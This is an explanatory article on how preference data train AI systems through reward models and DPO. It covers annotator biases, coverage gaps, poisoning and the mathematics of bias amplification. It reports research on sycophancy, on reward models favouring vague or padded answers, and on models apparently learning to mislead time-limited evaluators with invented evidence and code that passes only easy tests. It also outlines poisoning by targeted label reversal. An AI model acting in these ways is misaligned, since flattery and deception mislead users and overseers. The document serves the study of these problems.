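# Annotator bias, missing coverage and poisoning in the preference data used to align AI

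## How preference data become model behaviour

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two or more responses to it, and an annotator's judgement of which response is better. The annotator may be a person or an AI model standing in for one. Companies that build AI assistants use these data to align their language models, that is, to make the models behave more as the developers want.

Language models need this training because pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from text gathered largely from the web, teaches them only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders'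 rights. Post-training turns such a model into a usable assistant, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that uses preferences.

Those preferences can fail in three ways. Annotators may unintentionally favour the wrong things, the data may not cover some behaviour they should shape, or someone may corrupt the data on purpose. The effect of each failure is easiest to see by following one comparison through training.

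### From a judgement to a score

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how long it is. The language model, which has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, produces two responses. Response A gives the length and mentions that nobody can see the wall from the Moon. Response B gives the length and says the wall must be a wonderful sight from up there. An annotator reads both and picks A. The record contains the prompt, A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, but often not the annotator's reason for the choice.

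Developers use many thousands of such records to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

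$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) is the logistic function. Solving for the score gap gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that an annotator prefers A. If 60% of annotators would choose A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is zero at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%.

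Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y_w* is the chosen response and *y_l* the rejected one. With sixty records in favour of A and forty in favour of B, this loss is smallest at a gap of 0.41. Real datasets rarely hold a hundred judgements of the same pair, though; many hold one. The reward model has to pool evidence across different pairs, through features that responses share, such as correctness, length or a friendly tone. Any feature that helps to predict the choices can earn score, including features that nobody meant to reward.

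Only the differences between a reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt are meaningful, because adding ten points to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open account of how it post-trained a 106-billion-parameter model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored several public datasets with one reward model. Chosen responses averaged −4.23 and rejected responses −8.41 in one dataset, while the averages in another were 9.60 and 2.95. They warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers, because the scores share no zero point.

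### From scores to a policy

Researchers call the language model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution π(*y* | *x*) over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. The aim of the next step is a policy whose responses score highly without straying too far from the starting model, π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

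The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and the developer sets β, the price of departing from the start. The penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the answers varied. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

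The formula multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential of its score, then divides by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of exp(gap/β). For the 60% preference above, that factor is 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 when β is 0.1, so a modest difference in scores can become a large difference in behaviour. Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards the ones that score well.

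Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation above for the reward, which gives *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*), and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the *Z*(*x*) terms cancel and leave a loss on the policy alone:

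$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Here ρ_w is log(π/π_ref) for the chosen response, and ρ_l is the same quantity for the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

The policy therefore learns from the contrast between the two responses in a pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, showed how much the result can depend on which response is labelled as chosen. They studied sycophancy, the endorsement of a user's view even when it is false, and measured it as the share of correctly answered multiple-choice questions on which a model switched to a wrong answer once the user objected. They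 trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on pairs in which a large model had written every chosen response and a small model every rejected one. This raised the rate from about 12% before DPO to 35%. Training on the same texts with the labels reversed instead lowered it to 0.6%. Yet their audit of OLMo 3's preference data found no overt example of a model giving way to a user like this.

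Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they sample N responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. Another source of preference data is thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These apply to single responses rather than pairs, so developers either turn them into an additional reward signal or use a loss such as KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which only needs each response to be marked as good or bad.

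### Who makes the judgements

Preference data originally came from paid annotators, and some still does. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that these workers' judgements are what researchers call "human preferences" in technical papers, but project managers and clients often decide which values the labels should express.

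Users also supply judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Anthropic (2026) says that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

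Many developers outside the largest companies start from public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback relies instead on ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares UltraFeedback with four other public preference datasets.

AI models have since taken over much of the judging in open projects. OLMo 3's DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs of model-generated responses. For 125,000 of them, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from the outputs of 23 models. Another 125,000 needed no judge because the developers counted the larger model's response as the better one. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the pairs labelled by model size and the judged pairs improved different skills and worked best together. AI judges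 make it easier to label data at scale, but the data may inherit the judge's biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

A model can also learn preferences indirectly, through a reward model trained on other data. To train Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but not its human labels. Instead, a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored all of the policy's responses. Rufus-Air therefore learned the preferences in Skywork's training data, including any faults in them.

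### How much of post-training still rests on preferences

Preference data play a smaller part in training than they once did. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a reward model and reinforcement learning against that model, and little else. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how recipes changed after that. Open recipes in 2024 settled on SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. DeepSeek made that last stage central to its R1 model in January 2025, and several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and distil them into one.

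In one recent case, Rufus-Air, only the last of eight stages uses a reward model trained on preferences. Chang and colleagues put it last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 39% to 53%, while the mathematics and instruction-following scores the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

Developers also now use written principles for some of the training that once relied on preference data. One form is the rubric, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as a list of explicit criteria that a model judge checks one by one and combines into a reward. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that the "vast majority" of alignment training for the company's Claude 4 models was still RLHF on ordinary chat. Anthropic has since added documents about Claude's constitution, its statement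 of how the model should behave, and sample answers that reason through ethical problems.

Most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, as Djuhera and colleagues observe, so outsiders cannot quantify the share of training that still relies on them. Preferences now mostly decide things a program cannot check, such as tone, tact and when to contradict a user. Even a short preference stage can have a lasting effect. Blank and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 rose from 12% to 32% during DPO and then held steady through the stage with verifiable rewards.

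### Random noise and systematic error

Annotator mistakes such as a slip of the mouse or a hasty reading are usually fairly harmless. They add random label noise, meaning errors that do not depend on what the responses say. If 70% of annotators would prefer response A and 10% of labels flip at random, the recorded preference for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The score gap shrinks from about 0.85 to 0.66, but A stays ahead. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip. However, at a 10% flip rate, a developer needs roughly one and a half times as many comparisons to establish the same preference with the same confidence.

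Errors that depend on content can reverse the ranking of two answers even when few labels change. Suppose a quarter of all prompts contain a false belief, like the one about the Great Wall, and annotators judging carefully would choose the correcting answer on these prompts 70% of the time. If 40% of those choices switch to the agreeable answer because the correction seems rude, only 7% of all labels change, fewer than in the random case. But the correcting answer now wins just 42% of comparisons on these prompts, so a reward model that fits the data will score it below the agreeable answer. More data from the same annotators will only reinforce the wrong ranking. Loss functions that correct for random flips do not help, because they rest on the assumption that errors are unrelated to content.

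*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this kind of fault to the learned reward, which is an estimate of what annotators favour. Optimisation can amplify a bias already present in that reward, but does not create it.

It is hard to tell the two kinds of error apart in a real dataset. When Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model over their five datasets, it agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of the pairs in four of them. Some disagreements may come from arbitrary choices between near-identical responses, and others may reflect the reward model's own bias, since it also learned from preference data. The team then built a mixture from all five datasets, filtering on both prompt quality and preference order. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks. This suggests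 that many of the discarded pairs were harmful, but because the team used both filters, the result does not show how much of the harm came from wrong labels.

### Annotator bias, missing coverage and poisoning

Annotator bias is a systematic tendency to favour a feature that the training is not meant to reward, as with the agreeable answers above. It doesn't require bad intent, since annotators who follow their instructions conscientiously can still favour responses that sound more confident or are longer.

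Coverage is the extent to which the data contain comparisons relevant to the prompts and responses the trained model will meet or produce. It is missing when the data contain little or nothing on some alignment target, meaning a kind of behaviour, value, language or situation that the training is meant to get right. Coverage can be missing even if every label in the dataset is correct. The loss is computed only over recorded pairs, so if no prompt in the dataset contains a user's false belief, no label trains the reward model to rank the two Great Wall answers, yet it will still return a score for each. Anthropic's chat data for Claude 4 included no cases in which the model acts through software tools, and the company found that training that was enough for chat was not enough for tool use.

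Poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of training data to change what a model learns. An attacker might reverse labels, insert new pairs or submit dishonest ratings. Poisoning and annotator bias both put misleading data in the dataset, but they differ in intention, which cannot be seen in an individual record. If someone marks the flattering Great Wall answer as the better one, the dataset stores the same line whether that person liked the answer or wanted to corrupt the model. In practice, a biased annotator tends to show the same bias wherever the relevant feature appears, while an attacker can target a few records and select them with the developer's checks in mind.

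## What annotators reward besides quality

Annotator bias recurs across comparisons, so it should show up in the statistics of a large dataset. But it is hard to isolate, because the features annotators may be biased toward, such as length, often accompany good answers. A long reply to a medical question may win because it is long, or because it mentions a side effect that the short one leaves out. Counting how often the longer response wins can't separate these explanations.

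Some researchers deal with this by statistically controlling for other features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven public datasets after dropping questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each pair of responses as a handful of differences between them. A language model then described each difference in words, and a regression estimated how a response's chance of being preferred varied with each difference when the two responses were equally long. This method can find features that nobody thought to look for, but the results are correlations and don't prove that a feature caused the choice.

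Other researchers rewrite the responses themselves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add one of five features to an answer: extra words, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The team compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting can change other things too. They made 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three human judgements on each pair. Paid workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required knowledge of language research. They also tested four open reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges on the same pairs.

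### Length and layout

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduces a simulator for testing methods that learn from human feedback, reports that people strongly preferred longer outputs and outputs containing lists. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues changed only the length in their rewritten pairs, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time. Annotators seem to like what usually comes with length and to mildly dislike padding. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time.

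Developers have since tried to train this fault out, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. An older model ranked the correct answer first more often when it was padded, while several newer ones did so less often and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Three of the five models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which also supplied the scores for training Rufus-Air.

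The preference for lists and headings holds up better when researchers isolate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data used to train their four reward models. When only one response in a pair had a structured layout, it won 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where layout was the main difference, the reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people favoured it about as often.

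Movva and colleagues found the same preference for formatting with length held constant. On LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to elicit differences in values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points, though they estimate that 18% of annotators in that dataset prefer paragraphs.

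It is debatable whether this counts as a bias. A numbered list helps someone assembling a bookcase, and a developer may well want to reward it there. The preference becomes a fault when the reward model also applies it to a condolence letter or a philosophical argument. The 65.5% win rate for structured responses doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is better read as a measure of how much opportunity the reward model has to go wrong than as the share of labels that are wrong.

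### Jargon and vagueness

Raw counts can mislead about whether annotators like jargon. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. In the Skywork sample, however, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time, most likely because technical vocabulary in ordinary data often comes with technical knowledge. The reward models were far more tolerant of added jargon than people were, choosing the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time.

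The reward models also favored vague answers much more than humans did, choosing the vaguer version about 61% of the time. In one example, the question was how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. Most human annotators preferred an answer with specific technical detail, while the reward model preferred one that went through broad headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to prove false. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

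### Confident tone

A confident tone can affect whether annotators notice a mistake at all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) proposed that people are more likely to believe a statement presented confidently as fact, and that complex language might have a similar effect by making the writer seem intelligent and knowledgeable. If so, asking annotators to mark specific errors instead of giving an overall preference won't remove the bias, because the error marks are human judgements too. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive.

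Results from larger datasets are more mixed. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly were 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers were 8 points more likely to be preferred. But in PRISM, whose annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, asserting a definite opinion lowered that likelihood by 8 points, and declining to express any view lowered it by 14. These annotators wanted the model to engage with the subject without taking a side too firmly.

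The HH-RLHF figure probably overstates how much annotators dislike honest doubt, because an answer that expresses uncertainty may also contain less information. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and adding only a phrase saying the writer wasn't entirely sure. When the correct answer included the phrase, reward models' accuracy at ranking it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. The experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show how strongly people would react to the phrase.

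Confidence is also connected to length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long responses during reinforcement learning. The responses got shorter, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Agreement with the user

In the classic study of agreement, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing preference data. Annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, which suggested that their judgements, as well as the training method, contributed to the sycophancy. Reward models also often scored responses that agreed with the user above correct ones.

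Later experiments suggest that people's preference for agreeable answers depends on the kind of agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues used prompts that expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and rewrote the answers to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. People chose the more agreeable version only about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. This doesn't refute Sharma and colleagues, because an annotator may dislike gushing and still prefer an answer that shares their politics.

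The AI judges had a much stronger bias toward agreeable responses. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the agreeable version roughly 75–85% of the time. These models are now old, and newer judges may do better. But many open preference datasets contain labels from models of about that generation, so replacing human annotators with AI judges may have made this bias worse.

Agreement with users is easier to measure on questions of fact. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a user message suggesting a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. An older model had the highest rate, but a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. The researchers tried to subtract this tendency from the models' internal representations, but could not do so without also reducing agreement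 with users who were right. That makes sense if users are often right, since agreement is then partly a sign of a correct answer.

### Familiar-sounding text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, identified a subtler tilt, which they call typicality bias: annotators favour text that sounds familiar. They draw on psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. To measure familiarity, they used the probability that a pretrained model, before any preference training, gives to a text. Their model of the reward is

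$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Here *r*_true is the real usefulness of the response and π_ref is the pretrained model. If α is zero, annotators don't care about typicality. If it is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. For 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, the estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5. A response's chance of being the more helpful one was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the gap in predictability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. When the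 researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimate fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

A broader check used five smaller pretrained models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, so the results don't reflect only human judgments.

Annotators' preference for familiar text looks real, but some of it may not be a bias. Comparing equally correct answers doesn't control for clarity, and predictable sentences are often clear. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which raising the randomness of a model's output increased incoherence more than novelty, so annotators may have good reasons to reject improbable text. The case for calling the preference a bias is strongest where many answers are equally good, as with jokes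 or stories. In those cases, even a small preference can repeatedly decide which answer wins, until the trained model keeps producing the same joke or story.

Replacing human annotators with AI judges doesn't obviously avoid this problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reviews research finding that AI judges' apparent preference for their own writing is partly a preference for text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge, so any such preference probably comes mostly from pretraining.

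Reward models can also favour or penalise the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, positive in some cases and negative in others.

### Tastes that differ between datasets

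Annotators' biases vary between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users favor an informal tone, but PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature compared. Some of this variation comes from differences between the people, which a later section covers, and some from differences in what they were trying to do.

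Annotators' preferences about refusals matter most for safety. On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. The researchers read the examples and found that many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answer often contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on LMArena data picked the right response in only 8.9% of the safety cases on a standard benchmark, where guessing would have scored 25%. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points, so a developer who pools the two datasets is training on contradictory preferences.

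Some apparent preferences are artefacts of the prompts. In Community Alignment, a response lost 34 points for emphasising sustainability, even though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This seems to be because sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise environmental advice in general, even when someone asks how to cut their household emissions.

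### Reward models that exceed human bias

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 when people judged and +0.36 when reward models did. On the whole, people mildly disliked the additions, while reward models tended to score responses with them higher. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of cases.

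The researchers conclude that reward models turn faint patterns in their training data into strong preferences. Jargon fits this well. It was slightly favored in the training data, where it may have accompanied real expertise, and the reward models still tolerated it after the rewriting had removed that connection. The pattern doesn't hold for layout, where the reward models matched people, or for agreement, where they fell slightly below them.

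There are two reasons for caution about the size of the gap. First, the comparison doesn't measure how far a reward model departs from its own annotators, because different people judged the rewritten pairs and labelled the training data. Some of the Skywork labels may not be human at all, since *Verbalized Sampling* describes that collection as "hybrid". Second, three votes per pair give a noisy measure of human preference. The published agreement rate for length was 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which means that only about one pair in six was unanimous. Even a reward model that had learned average human taste perfectly would disagree with many of the two-to-one majorities. The differences in how often people and reward models chose the longer or more technical version are more convincing, because they don't depend on getting each pair right.

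The team then tried to repair the reward models by adding training pairs in which only the rejected response had the unwanted feature. To make these, they took existing pairs where neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. Adding 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and reward models chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

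The averages conceal large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
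| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The reward models had not favored formatting and agreement more than humans did, so the new pairs pushed them below the human level, and disagreement rose slightly. The method trains a reward model to score a feature lower, so it helps only when the developer has first checked that the model overvalues that feature. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked. The share of longer versions chosen fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the share of jargon-heavy ones fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

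### Errors annotators cannot detect

In all these cases, a more careful annotator could have seen what was wrong. But some errors are too hard to find in the time available, and then even a conscientious annotator will reward whichever answer *looks* correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to try to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the code and write their own tests.

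The researchers collected these judgements on the outputs of a model before and after RLHF. For the stories they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then known. For programming, the reward was simply whether the code passed the two easiest tests, a stand-in for what the students checked. After RLHF, human approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two story settings and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely improved. Evaluators also became worse at their job:

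| Setting | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In one setting, evaluators gave wrong verdicts on the stories more than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. When the story model was wrong, they accepted its answer 65–70% of the time after RLHF, up from 41–47% before. Evaluators' comments pointed to invented or selectively chosen evidence and to arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming model had learned to write less readable code that still passed the tests evaluators were likely to try.

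The claim that RLHF *caused* this is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs. The most damaging one cut the stories used in training so short that around 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer. A model cannot learn to answer correctly from such examples, so about the only way left to earn reward on them is to learn to sound convincing.

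Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model. Replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and making the setup somewhat more realistic made the misleading behaviour disappear, although the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, the result reversed, and RLHF appeared to improve correctness greatly. They reran only one of the three settings, so the programming result has been criticised but not rerun. They say they aren't disputing the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

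Some of the original evidence still holds because it concerns the evaluators more than the training. Even before RLHF, the evaluators misjudged about four in ten story answers and three in ten programs. Wen and colleagues also found that the students' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with passing the two easiest tests (0.59) than with being correct (0.49). Time-limited judgements of difficult tasks therefore contain a sizeable error that depends on how the answer looks. It is not yet known how readily a properly trained model learns to exploit that error.

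### Whether distressing work shifts judgements

Annotators' judgements might also change with their state of mind. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who label distressing material, or who work under sustained stress, may gradually come to prefer different responses. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measured effect.

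A reward model learns from an average over the states its annotators were in, such as exhaustion, so a persistent shift in those states would act as a systematic error, not random noise. Suppose annotators normally choose an emotionally validating answer 45% of the time, but exhausted ones choose it 70% of the time. If exhausted annotators supply 30% of the labels, the validating answer wins 52.5% of comparisons, reversing the ranking. The usual quality check flags annotators who disagree with their colleagues, so it would miss this shift if everyone worked under the same conditions.

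The stress proposed to affect annotators' labels could come from two sources. Workers might move between moderating harmful content and ranking responses for the same contractor, and carry the strain of moderation into their ranking, or the ranking itself might expose them to distressing conversations. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, and much less concerns people who rank chatbot answers.

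Their audit would look for a characteristic style in the output of public models. The markers include how soon and how strongly a response validates the user's feelings, and how much of it comes before any advice. They chose these markers because ordinary sentiment scores can't distinguish a measured therapeutic reply from one that rushes to reassure. They set out five predictions and the effect sizes that would count as support in an initial audit, but they still have to show that the markers are reliable.

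Finding the style would not confirm the hypothesis, since rested annotators may like warm replies too. A more direct test would compare the same person's choices before and after distressing work. Public datasets rarely allow this because, although they often include timestamps and sometimes annotator identifiers, they almost never include workloads, breaks or what each person had read earlier in the day. The companies and contractors that run the annotation are the ones who could collect those records.

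## How training enlarges a bias in the labels

If annotators choose the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons, the trained model can end up agreeing far more than 60% of the time, because developers train it to score highly rather than to reproduce the annotators' mix of choices. It can also end up agreeing less often. Shapira and colleagues derived the condition that determines which happens.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

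The derivation starts from the exact solution for the trained policy, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales. It is convenient to write *k* = 1/β, so that a larger *k* means stronger optimisation. Let *g*(*y*) equal 1 if a response shows the behaviour in question, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, the share of responses showing the behaviour after training is

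$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{kr}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

where the averages on the right run over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the share before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[g\,e^{kr}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{kr}\big]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{kr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

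The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's own responses. Agreement with the user can therefore become more common even if the reward model doesn't reward agreement itself, for example if agreeing responses happen to be better written and score higher for that reason.

The formula becomes easier to use after splitting the responses into two groups. Let *p* be the starting share of agreeing responses, and let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the average of e^(*kr*) among agreeing and correcting responses. Then

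$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user's mistake, that these answers win 60% of comparisons against answers that correct it, and that all answers within each group have the same score. As before, a 60% win rate means a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At an optimisation strength of 5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.9, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to about 65%.

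The same calculation with other win rates and strengths, always starting from 20%, gives these shares:

| Win rate of agreeing answers | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 52% | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 70% | 37% | 95% | 99.9% |

In the top row, annotators slightly prefer corrections to agreement, and training nearly eliminates agreement. Strong optimisation is harmful only if the reward favours the worse response.

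The increase also depends on the starting share. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is confident of its facts and almost never gives in to the user, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, so the share barely changes. This is true in absolute terms, but with a 60% win rate and a strength of 5, a share that starts at 1% still rises to about 7%, which means many more bad answers in a product with millions of users.

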